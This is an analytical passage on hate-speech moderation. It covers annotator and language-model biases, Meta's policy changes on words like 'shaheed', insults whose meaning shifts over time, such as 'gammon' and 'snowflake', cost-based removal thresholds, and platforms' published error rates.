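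The choice of experts also matters. Of the 299 public comments the Board received about the flag, 271 came from sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 101 about "shaheed", 72 came from the United States and Canada and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. Some of the North Americans may speak Arabic, and the Board also held regional discussions. But a company that based its guidance mainly on the comments would learn more about what the word means to North Americans than to people in Cairo or Amman.

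The date of the training data affects which uses a classifier learns. The Board's researchers counted posts containing the slogan over roughly a year. About 98% of the English posts came after the October 7 attacks, compared with 64% of the Arabic ones. A classifier trained on the English posts would learn the slogan almost entirely from its use during the war. One trained on data from 2022 might have had hardly any examples of it.

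### Annotators' politics

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how annotators' beliefs relate to their labels. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then asked the participants about their politics and attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?" The table shows how the participants' answers correlated with how racist they rated these five posts.

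| Participant's attitude or politics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

A correlation of −0.44 means that politics alone accounts for about 19% of the variation in these ratings. The figure for racist beliefs may be partly circular. The questionnaire measured whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and some of the posts express those same views, so people who agree with these posts are unlikely to call them racist.

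Race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. A racially balanced group of annotators could therefore still produce different labels depending on their politics.

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts. The more conservative annotators, though more lenient about some other posts, rated posts in African American English as more racist. The association was particularly strong for posts containing the n-word spelled with a final "a". Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings of anti-Black posts with Perspective API's scores. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

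Differences like these can reverse a majority vote. Suppose 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives consider a post hateful, and a share *w* of the annotators are liberal and the rest conservative. The share who label the post hateful is then

0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*,

which exceeds one half when *w* is above 0.4. A group that is two-thirds liberal would usually label the post hateful, and a group that is two-thirds conservative would usually label it acceptable, although no one has changed their mind. The first study had about twice as many liberals as conservatives.

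These results come from Americans judging posts about race, so they don't show how annotators would disagree about the slogan or "shaheed". A platform would have to measure that disagreement separately for each sign, preferably in the countries where people use it.

### Language models' leanings

A platform that replaces annotators with a language model takes on the model's tendencies instead of the annotators'. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of which combined one of 125 groups with an insult and often a threat. For 98 of the groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows six systems' average scores for the same hateful sentences about two of the groups.

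| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Mistral's service averaged 0.94 for hateful sentences about all groups, so its high score for "woke people" doesn't show a left-wing bias. Comparing groups within one system is more informative. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as identical attacks on "woke people". Its developers may have wanted this, since hate speech rules usually protect religion but often don't protect political views. Platform operators who used the service would apply the same distinction, perhaps without knowing it.

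The systems also scored friendly sentences differently. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.96 and GPT-4o gave 0. Both scores are defensible because the wording is kind but the people it praises belong to an extremist movement. Meta faced a similar question when someone called a listed person "shaheed".

Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so the models used their own. A detailed rule might reduce the disagreement. All seven systems are also much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, and the study's artificial sentences don't test disputed slogans or symbols.

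In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six language models answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 invented people, then judge whether content was harmful in the most politically extreme of those roles. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but models in roles with similar politics tended to agree with each other, especially the larger models. On political content, the models tended to defend their assigned side.

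Accuracy may not reveal this kind of bias, because a model can make the same number of mistakes while shifting them from one side's posts to the other's. A platform should therefore compare wrong removals on each side of a dispute, and do the same for missed abuse. It should also test any role it assigns the model in its instructions, since even a seemingly harmless description could affect the results.

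### When the rule changes and the language does not

On January 7, 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". Meta (2025) explains that it wanted to address overenforcement and allow more freedom of expression. The new policy allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, which the old one had prohibited. The meaning of these insults stayed the same, but their correct label under Meta's rules changed from "violating" to "acceptable".

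The change also covered old posts because, as the Oversight Board noted in the flag case, Meta applies updated policies to everything on its platforms, regardless of when it was posted. A classifier trained on labels from 2024 would therefore keep removing posts that Meta now allows. Some labels needed no revision, though, since Meta and the Board both concluded that the new rules made no difference to the two flag posts.

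The new rule for "shaheed" had a similar effect. Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifiers, and for years reviewers had to mark every use of the word to refer to a listed person as a violation. Suppose 8,000 of the posts labeled this way contained no signal of violence and broke no other rule. Those labels became wrong when the rule changed. If Meta then added 800 correctly labeled posts of the same kind and retrained on everything, 91% of these posts would still be labeled "violating", and the classifier would probably keep removing such posts.

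Besides collecting new examples, Meta would therefore have to relabel the old posts or leave them out. Its reviewers record which policy they applied to each post, which should help Meta find the affected labels.

A label can follow the current rule correctly and still reflect one side of a dispute. Meta's January 2025 policy used the word "transgenderism", which many trans people consider derogatory. In April 2025 the Board asked Meta to remove the word, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025). GLAAD called the word "dehumanizing" and criticized the Board for leaving up anti-trans posts in the same ruling. A loaded word in a policy could influence the annotators and language models that apply it.

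### The case for an official list

A platform could avoid some of these choices by following court rulings and government lists. In the case of the South African flag, the Nelson Mandela Foundation and AfriForum, an organization that campaigns for Afrikaner interests, argued their cases in public, a court gave its reasons, and a higher court upheld the result. The South African Human Rights Commission told the Board that this "settled legal position sets a clear standard" for platforms, according to Politicsweb's *Commission says flag, like OK symbol, constitutes “hate speech”* (2024). Meta's executives have no comparable authority to decide what the flag means to South Africans.

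A fixed public list also tells users in advance what they can't post. Annotators who only check whether a sign is on the list have less to disagree about, so their politics and the choice of language model matter less. Appeals become simpler too. Meta keeps its list secret, so it gives users little of this predictability.

### The case against an official list

Meta sought certainty in its old rule for "shaheed", which combined a list based partly on US government designations with a fixed interpretation of the word. The rule was easy to apply consistently, but it led to the removal of many harmless posts, especially those by Arabic speakers. The Oversight Board found no research showing that the use of the word caused violence.

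A worldwide platform would also have to choose whose list to follow. The US House of Representatives and the court in Münster reached different conclusions about the slogan within months of the attacks. Some governments would list their opponents' symbols, and a platform that had promised to follow official lists would find it hard to refuse. Official lists can go out of date, as the ADL's glossary did.

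Even the South African ruling can't be reduced to a list of banned symbols, because it covers only "gratuitous" displays. A classifier that removed every picture of the flag would also remove the journalism and scholarship that the court exempted. Someone still has to judge whether each post is gratuitous, so annotators' and models' leanings again affect the decisions.

Official lists seem more useful for identifying organizations than for interpreting words and symbols, because a government can investigate whether a group carried out an attack but can't decide what millions of people mean by a slogan. Where a court has ruled on a word or symbol, a platform could apply the ruling in that country and its own rule elsewhere, as Meta did when it restricted the slogan in Germany. In South Africa, this approach might have meant blocking the soldier post, which the Board's majority wanted to leave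 up.

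## Everyday words that became insults

When Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025, the correct labels for some insults changed even though people used the words as before. With "gammon" and "snowflake", the usage changed instead, so a classifier can mislabel them even if the policy stays the same.

Gammon is cured ham, but in the late 2010s the word also became a British insult for red-faced, usually older men with right-wing views. A snowflake is a crystal of snow, but the word can also be an insult for someone who thinks they are uniquely special or who takes offense too easily. Both words are still used literally. "The gammon was too salty" and "some gammon shouted at the waiter" are easy to tell apart, but "what a gammon" could refer to a roast or a politician, depending on the photo posted with it.

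Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues observe in *Hatevolution* (2025) that "gammon" came to refer to people as well as food, moved into political discussions and turned negative, all at the same time. Some terms for Asian people changed mainly in tone, becoming more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. A change of topic helps a classifier tell the insult from the food, since recipes rarely mention Brexit, but there may be no such clue when only the tone changes.

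A classifier that recognizes the new sense still has to determine whether the post breaks a rule. People who call someone a snowflake are usually mocking that person's sensitivity or politics, which hate speech rules often don't protect, so the insult can be allowed.

### An Italian detector, 2018 to 2019

*Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) was, by its own account, the first study of how hate speech detectors perform over time. It grew out of an Italian platform that monitored tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The platform's classifier was trained on 2017 data but scored tweets from late 2018 onward. Florio and colleagues compared the same kind of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), with AlBERTo, a small language model pretrained on Italian tweets. They trained both on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on roughly 2,000 tweets from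 each month between September 2018 and February 2019.

AlBERTo's F1 score on hateful tweets fell from 0.56 in September to 0.33 in February, and the SVM's fell from 0.54 to 0.26. Franzese and colleagues cite the study as evidence of sharp losses over time, but hateful tweets also fell from 32.5% of the September sample to 8.6% of the February one. As with the rare harmful posts in QueerReclaimLex, a smaller share of hateful tweets alone lowers F1, even if the model works as well as before.

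In September, AlBERTo caught 54% of the hateful tweets and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. That is 174 correct flags and 116 wrong ones per 1,000 tweets. At the same rates, February's smaller share of hateful tweets would have produced 46 correct flags and 157 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.32. The actual F1 was 0.33, so the smaller share is enough to explain the whole fall.

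The tweets may not have become less hateful, either. Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators missed some newer abuse because the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years.

Comparing different training sets on the same month's tweets avoids the problem of the changing mix. The table gives macro F1 for February 2019.

| Training data | Approximate number of tweets | AlBERTo | SVM |
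|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 11,000 | 0.587 | 0.517 |
| January 2019 | 2,000 | 0.673 | 0.592 |
| September 2018 to January 2019 | 10,000 | 0.679 | 0.624 |
| January 2019 and 2015–2017 | 13,000 | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| September 2018 to January 2019 and 2015–2017 | 21,000 | 0.667 | 0.611 |

Two thousand tweets from the previous month were far more useful for training than 11,000 old ones. Both models did best when trained on all the recent months without the old data. For AlBERTo, though, the improvement over training on January alone is too small to mean much, because Florio and colleagues happened to train it twice on the same combination of data in the October test, and the two average scores differed by 0.017.

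The old and new tweets differed in length as well as age. Twitter's software had cut the old tweets off at 140 characters, so they averaged 24 words, whereas the test tweets were complete and averaged 38. Some of the benefit of recent data may therefore have come from training on complete tweets. Florio and colleagues estimate that training data remains useful to AlBERTo for at most six months, but they couldn't have found a longer limit because their recent data covers only six months and they had no data from the first eight months of 2018.

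The study also says little about words like "gammon". To find out what had changed, Florio and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common in each month's tweets:

weirdness = (the word's share of all words that month) / (its share of all words in the old training data).

Some changes in the list reflected new topics rather than new meanings. In January 2019, it included many references to the *Sea-Watch*, a rescue ship that the Italian government had barred from its ports. In November and December, it included the Global Compact for Migration, a United Nations agreement.

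### GPT-4o's falling score

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested whether language models have similar trouble by asking 20 models to classify each of 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic". GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year. The table shows its scores alongside those of three other systems. FLAN-T5-large and mT0-large are freely available language models.

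| F1 score | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, other posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FLAN-T5-large, hateful posts | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| mT0-large, hateful posts | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Perspective API, hateful posts | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

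Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so fail to recognize newer ones. The reported training cutoffs are September 2021 or later. GPT-4o's is October 2023, more than a year after the last post, so the cutoff can't explain any extra difficulty it had with later posts.

They may not have been harder at all. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, labeled every post harmless. If *s* is the share of posts that really are harmless, such a model has a precision of *s* and a recall of 1 on them, so

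F1 = 2*s* / (1 + *s*), and therefore *s* = F1 / (2 − F1).

Its F1 on harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022. The share of hateful posts must therefore have fallen from about 50% to about 29%, much as it did in the Italian data. These shares can also be used to estimate how often the other systems were right.

| | Hateful posts caught, 2017 | Hateful posts caught, 2022 | Other posts wrongly flagged, 2017 | Other posts wrongly flagged, 2022 |
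|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 31% | 36% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 79% | 70% | 41% | 45% |
| mT0-large | 49% | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| Perspective API | 35% | 34% | 8% | 8% |

GPT-4o caught the same share of hateful posts in both years. The change in the mix of hateful and harmless posts would alone have lowered its F1 from 0.76 to about 0.63, four-fifths of the fall. The rest comes from an increase in harmless posts wrongly flagged, which could easily be chance, since the sample probably has only about 70 harmless posts from 2017. The study's example of long-term decline is mT0-large, but that model's estimated rates hardly changed. FLAN-T5-large may really have gotten worse, but that could also be chance because there are so few posts from 2017.

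### What the Reddit posts were

The posts are also a poor source for studying changes in English. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. The researchers collected comments in the languages of Singapore and its neighbors and filtered out English. About 81% of the 15,000 comments are in Indonesian and 11% in Malay.

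Haber and colleagues ran the whole dataset through Google Translate to test an English model. *Hatevolution* describes its data as the English version of the dataset, and its 3,000 posts match the size of the test set, so the 20 models most likely read machine translations. A translator may translate a new Indonesian insult literally or replace it with an older English one. In either case, the test no longer measures whether a model knows the new sense. Haber and colleagues' English model found only 50% of the attacks, compared with 68% for the best Indonesian model, so translation seems to have hidden some of the abuse.

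"Hateful" also describes the labels only loosely, because Haber and colleagues' annotators marked attacks on anyone or anything, including a convenience store. About 71% of the attacks targeted an individual, and only 9% targeted a social group. All three annotators agreed on just under half of the comments.

### Pairs of sentences with and without new words

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a neologism from 2020 to 2023 in place of a more familiar word. Some neologisms were new names, such as "long covid", some were new formations, such as "doomscrolling", and others were old words with a new meaning, such as "ice", which owners of electric cars use for a petrol car. Because both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, a model should give them the same label.

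Six of the 20 models changed their answer on more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large did so most often, on 16%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Perspective API changed only 3% of its answers and had the highest macro F1, at 0.71. A few models never changed their answer, but only because they gave every sentence the same label.

This is better evidence of a problem with new words than the yearly scores, since the mix of posts can't affect it. But a model may also change its answer when one familiar word replaces another. The study doesn't report how often that happens, so it isn't clear how much of the 9% for GPT-4o is due to the words being new.

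Most of the changed answers can't have involved insults. OpenAI's moderation service labeled every sentence harmless, and its score implies that only about 6% of them were hateful. The pairs most like "gammon", in which an old word has a new meaning, caused slightly fewer changes than the others, averaging 5.3% across the models compared with about 6.5%.

### Do older benchmarks still rank models correctly?

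*Hatevolution* also concludes that fixed benchmarks, whose examples are undated, don't reliably show how well models handle changing language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the 20 models on four such benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from the dated Reddit posts, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

All four correlations were negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, which would mean models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse on the dated posts. But with only 20 models, all four 90% confidence intervals include zero. For HateCheck, a widely used set of short test sentences, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13.

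A more basic problem is that the reported correlations don't match the study's own scores. Ranking the same 20 models by their published HateCheck scores and by their average scores on the Reddit posts gives a correlation of about +0.70. The correlations for the other three benchmarks are between +0.66 and +0.75. A calculation mistake seems the most likely explanation. Models that did well on the older benchmarks also tended to do well on the dated posts, though that doesn't show how any of them would handle "gammon".

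### Better evidence that time matters

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measured how well language models pretrained on text from different years predicted text from other years. The models did best on text from close to their training year, and worse on later text than on earlier text. The study concerns language in general, so it doesn't show how much of this decline in performance would carry over to hate speech.

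The best-designed dataset for that question is the Persian *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), which has 1,000 tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. Half of each year's tweets were random, and the other half came in equal numbers from ten bands of a hate classifier's scores. This should limit yearly variation in the share of hateful tweets. Such variation was the main weakness of the Italian and Reddit samples.

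Existing Persian detectors had an F1 of 79% on the dataset and did worse on tweets from the earlier years. Detectors that had simply failed to keep up with new insults would be expected to do worst on the newest tweets.

People can have the same difficulty. Among the tweets that expressed hatred indirectly, Bokaei and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about those that relied on cultural or historical references, mainly because some annotators did not recognize them.

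### Reading today's insult into older texts

A model that has learned a word's current use as an insult can also flag the word where no one meant it as one. "Retarded" appears 12,160 times in a collection of US newspapers that ends in 1964, and for most of the period covered, it ordinarily meant "delayed". A model that treats the word as a slur in every period would misread a 1920s report on retarded crop growth. Franzese and colleagues attribute this bias to training, because models learn mostly from recent web text and developers then tune them to follow modern moderation policies.

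They had to work around the bias to build HALTT, a list of English words that turned into insults but kept a plain sense. They started with nine existing lists of abusive words and narrowed them down:

| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular words of at least four letters that have a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Require a neutral sense, a sense tagged derogatory or offensive, and at least four uses in both old and modern texts | 2,503 |
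| Show a model the definitions but not the word | 522 |
| Have two models judge which words were hateful in the early twentieth century and which are now | 23 |
| Check the definitions and examples by hand | 19 |

The 19 words have 117 senses between them, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. "Snowflake" has six neutral senses, including a white-flowered plant, and three derogatory ones. The list also includes "curry", "pansy", "tart", "scab", "Karen" and "ratchet", but not "gammon".

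The old texts were about 50 million newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964, and the modern ones were about as many posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the old texts and 1,923 times in the modern ones, while "shill" appears 338 times in the old texts and 1,115 times in the modern ones. These counts combine all senses of each word, so they don't show when it became an insult. Neither collection covers 1965 to 2000, a gap that includes Wiktionary's 1996 example of "snowflake" for someone who thinks they are special.

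### The step that hides the word

Franzese and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the list of definitions for each word, without dates, and asked whether the word had at least one offensive meaning and one inoffensive meaning. They hid the word itself to avoid bias, because a model that sees "retarded" may react to the slur and overlook the harmless meaning. With only the definitions, the model has to base its answer on what they describe.

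The idea is sensible, but the study doesn't compare the results with those from a model that could see the words, so it doesn't show how much hiding them helped. The definitions can also reveal the word, since most models could probably guess which word means "a crystal of snow".

It is also puzzling that the model rejected 79% of the 2,503 words that reached this step, because all of them already had a neutral sense and one that Wiktionary tagged as derogatory or offensive. By those tags, the correct answer was "yes" every time. When Franzese and colleagues added example quotations and two solved cases to the prompt, the model rejected only 3%. They considered this version too weak and, after checking a sample of the rejected words by hand, used the stricter one. Wiktionary may apply these tags too broadly, but a small model may also fail to detect an offensive sense when its definition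 is mildly worded.

In the next step, Franzese and colleagues gave the two Gemini 3 models the words themselves. Each model judged every word in two roles, as a linguist from the early twentieth century and as a modern specialist in online safety. A word counted as changed if the model labelled it hateful in only one role. Because the runs agreed so little, they ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the 23 words that both models had identified as changed. They then checked the list manually and removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

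However, the two roles had different rules. The early linguist had to list only words that attack people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The modern specialist also had to list "offensive pejoratives" and words that demean people based on "social categories". A word could therefore appear to have changed only because the modern rule was broader. "Swine" is probably an example. HALTT lists it as a neutral word that became an insult, but a character in Shakespeare already calls Richard III a "foul swine". "Scab", meaning a worker who refuses to join a strike, may be another example.

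Franzese and colleagues chose five words in advance, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", to check that the process didn't discard obvious cases, and it kept all five. The result for "snowflake" proves little, because the instructions to the early linguist listed it as not offensive.

### What HALTT leaves out

Every word on the list moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs, while the modern collection is full of them. This method would have trouble finding a word that started as a slur and became acceptable, as "queer" did for many people. The list also covers only English, and the newspaper text contains errors because the software that converts scanned pages into text often misreads them. One of the published counts appears to be for the wrong word, "knocker" instead of "knacker".

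Like the dog-whistle glossary, HALTT would make a poor ban list. Its words also have harmless meanings, and some of its insults don't attack people for their race, religion or another protected characteristic. For example, "shill" accuses someone of secretly promoting a product or a cause for money, and "scab" is an ordinary word in strikes. The list is more useful for choosing test cases, as Franzese and colleagues propose. A tester could check whether a classifier leaves up curry recipes but catches "curry" when it is used as an insult for South Asians. Franzese and colleagues have not yet tested any classifier this way, so HALTT doesn't show how often current systems confuse the two uses.

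## What wrong removals and missed abuse cost

A classifier that can't distinguish "curry" the dish from "curry" the insult will sometimes make mistakes. The platform can choose whether to wrongly remove more harmless posts or miss more abuse, and that choice should depend on how much harm each mistake does.

### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post is abusive, C_wrong the cost of a wrong removal and C_missed the cost of missed abuse. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *p* × C_missed. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when

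*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_wrong,

which is the same as

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold for removal is a 50% probability of abuse. If a wrong removal is four times as harmful as missed abuse, the threshold rises to 80%. If missed abuse is four times as harmful, it falls to 20%. Two platforms that use the same classifier but weigh these harms differently could therefore both follow the rule correctly and make opposite decisions about the same post.

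The rule works only if the model's score is a true probability, and often it isn't. For instance, a model trained on data in which half the posts are abusive will usually score posts too high on a platform where few are. A platform can correct for this by having annotators label a sample of posts that scored around 0.8 and counting how many are abusive.

### An illustrative example with one word and two groups

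Suppose, for illustration, that a word is abusive in 90% of posts by the out-group and 10% of posts by the in-group. The table shows what happens to 1,000 posts as the in-group's share of them grows.

| | In-group writes 20% of posts | In-group writes 60% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts by the out-group | 720 | 360 |
| Abusive posts by the in-group | 20 | 60 |
| Acceptable posts by the out-group | 80 | 40 |
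| Acceptable posts by the in-group | 180 | 540 |
| Pooled probability of abuse | 74% | 42% |

A classifier that has no information about the speaker or the context can only give every post the pooled probability. If that is 74% and the threshold is 50%, it removes all 1,000 posts, and 26% of the removals are wrong. If the in-group's share then rises to 60%, perhaps because more of its members have joined the platform, the probability falls to 42%. If the classifier still removes everything, 58% of the removals are now wrong, although no speaker has changed what they mean. In-group members wrote 540 of the 580 wrongly removed posts.

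Retraining the classifier on the new mix of posts would lower its score to 42%, so it would leave every post up and miss 420 abusive ones. That is better than 580 wrong removals if the two errors are equally harmful, but it is still a lot of abuse. A classifier that could use context to tell the two groups' posts apart would remove only the out-group's and make 100 mistakes with either mix, which no threshold on the pooled score can achieve.

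### What a wrong removal costs

A single deleted post may be a small loss, but strikes add up and can lead to a suspension. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists contact with friends, old memories and sometimes a crucial source of income among the things suspended users can lose. The centre is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user over a post it treated as hate speech. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike.

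Few suspended users get a decision based on the content at issue. Between June 2025 and March 2026, more than 14,000 people asked the centre to review a suspension, and over 5,000 of these requests fell within its scope. The centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of those cases, and it sided with the user in 35% of them. In most of the other eligible cases, the platform did not supply the post, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Its rulings don't bind the platform. Most of these suspensions had nothing to do with hateful signs, but a user with a strike for a reclaimed slur would face the same procedure. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then a post about a protest or a drag show has lost most of its value.

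Evidence about lost reach is weaker. *Flagged for Being Queer* (Cohen, 2024) describes research by Dorn and colleagues in which non-binary users of X received fewer likes, retweets and followers than other users, and classifiers gave their tweets higher toxicity scores. The non-binary users were also less active, which could explain much of the difference in likes, retweets and followers, so the findings don't show that the toxicity scores reduced their reach.

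Self-censorship is harder still to measure, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write. A user who gets a strike for greeting a friend with a reclaimed slur may stop using the word, move to a private group or leave the platform, and the platform's data would look much the same as if the user had lost interest.

### What missed abuse costs

The systematic review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* found that people exposed to hateful content had more negative attitudes toward the groups it targeted, had more psychological distress, and were more likely to be involved in interpersonal violence. People who already dislike a group may seek out content that attacks it, which could explain some of these links. The evidence on attitudes is stronger because it includes eight experiments. The effects were moderate for explicit attitudes and small for stereotypes.

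Slurs seem to do more harm than general insults. In *Not “just words”*, participants saw a homophobic slur, a neutral label for gay people or a general insult. Those who saw the slur associated fewer human-related words with gay people than the others did. In a second study, where the words appeared too briefly to notice, those exposed to the slur also kept more physical distance from a gay man.

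Repeated exposure may make this worse. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, combined two nationwide surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, with an experiment on 76. They argue that people who often encounter hate speech become less sensitive to it and then more prejudiced. The surveys can't establish that order of events, and the experiment was small. But if the argument is right, the harm from each missed post depends partly on how much other abuse the platform leaves up, so a fixed C_missed for each post is a simplification.

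Abuse also drives people away. According to *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, gay and bisexual players were more likely than heterosexual players to respond to hate speech by taking a break from the game. A high removal threshold leaves more abuse up, so it can reduce the speech of the people it is supposed to protect from wrong removals.

### Reclaimed slurs can also hurt listeners

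The threshold rule assigns no harm to an acceptable post that stays up. Three Polish experiments suggest this is wrong for some reclaimed slurs. In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska report that gay people's mood fell after they heard slurs in a reclaimed setting, and that hearing them did not soften the effect of ordinary hate speech.

*Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which participants thought they were rating software that cleans up recordings of conversations in crowded places. In the first experiment, 489 heterosexual adults heard either neutral statements about gay people or clips with a slur. Half of those who heard the slur were told that the recording came from a pride parade, and the rest that it came from an unspecified public gathering. All participants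 then rated new examples of ordinary anti-gay hate speech.

Conservatives and moderates who had heard the "pride parade" clips found the later hate speech less offensive than did those who had heard neutral statements, and were less accepting of gay people. The effect was not significant among liberals. A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, had similar results.

The third experiment involved 181 gay people. Their mood fell about as much after clips with reclaimed slurs as after clips with ordinary hate speech, and software that analyzed their facial expressions detected similar levels of negative emotion. Neither kind of clip made them feel less powerful or increased their internalized homophobia.

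These results deserve some weight, but they don't show that platforms should remove reclaimed slurs. Listeners in the first experiment had little more than a remark about a parade to suggest that the use was friendly, whereas a drag performer's followers know who is speaking and have chosen to listen. The clips were short, and hostile rhetoric about LGBT people is common in Poland. The experiments also measured the harm to listeners but not the benefits to speakers. *When is self-labeling seen as reclaiming* (Sturaro, Suitner and Fasoli, 2023) found that participants from sexual minorities considered a gay man's use of a homophobic label for himself less offensive than heterosexual participants did. This is consistent with the experiments, because a word that no longer offends someone can still bring back bad memories.

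The rule can take this harm into account. If an acceptable post costs its listeners C_heard, the threshold becomes

(C_wrong − C_heard) / (C_wrong − C_heard + C_missed).

When a wrong removal is four times as harmful as missed abuse, even a C_heard as large as C_missed only lowers the threshold from 80% to 75%. When the two errors are equally harmful and C_heard is half as large as either, the threshold drops from 50% to 33%, so many more posts would be removed. There is a moral objection to counting the effect on conservative listeners, because gay speakers would lose their posts to other people's prejudice. The effect on gay listeners is a better reason to act, though a warning screen might be enough.

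### Meta's published error rates

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate, which excludes removals in large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so even one in ten would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

Wrong removals can look trivial when they are measured against all posts instead of all removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals was wrong, and that these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of millions of mistakes. Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly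 more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

After Meta loosened its rules and enforcement in January 2025, it said it had halved its mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Higher thresholds would produce this pattern, but Meta had changed several things at once. It attributed a further increase in bullying and harassment in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how reviewers labeled its samples.

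### What the EU reports add and omit

Meta's worldwide figures cover only precision. The EU's new standard reports must also include recall, which falls as more abuse is missed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first of these reports, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows what five platforms reported for their automated moderation.

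| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 86% | 0.15% |

According to Facebook's own figures, its automation missed almost as many violations as it caught. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, which is possible after rounding because nearly all posts are acceptable.

YouTube's recall is so low that it is hard to believe. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. If the precision and recall in the table applied to all of them, there would have been about 17 billion violations in six months, or almost 40 for every person in the EU. YouTube probably measured something else or made a mistake. High values need checking too, because recall depends on how a platform looks for the violations it missed. A platform that checks only posts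 its systems have already flagged will find very few, so its recall will look high.

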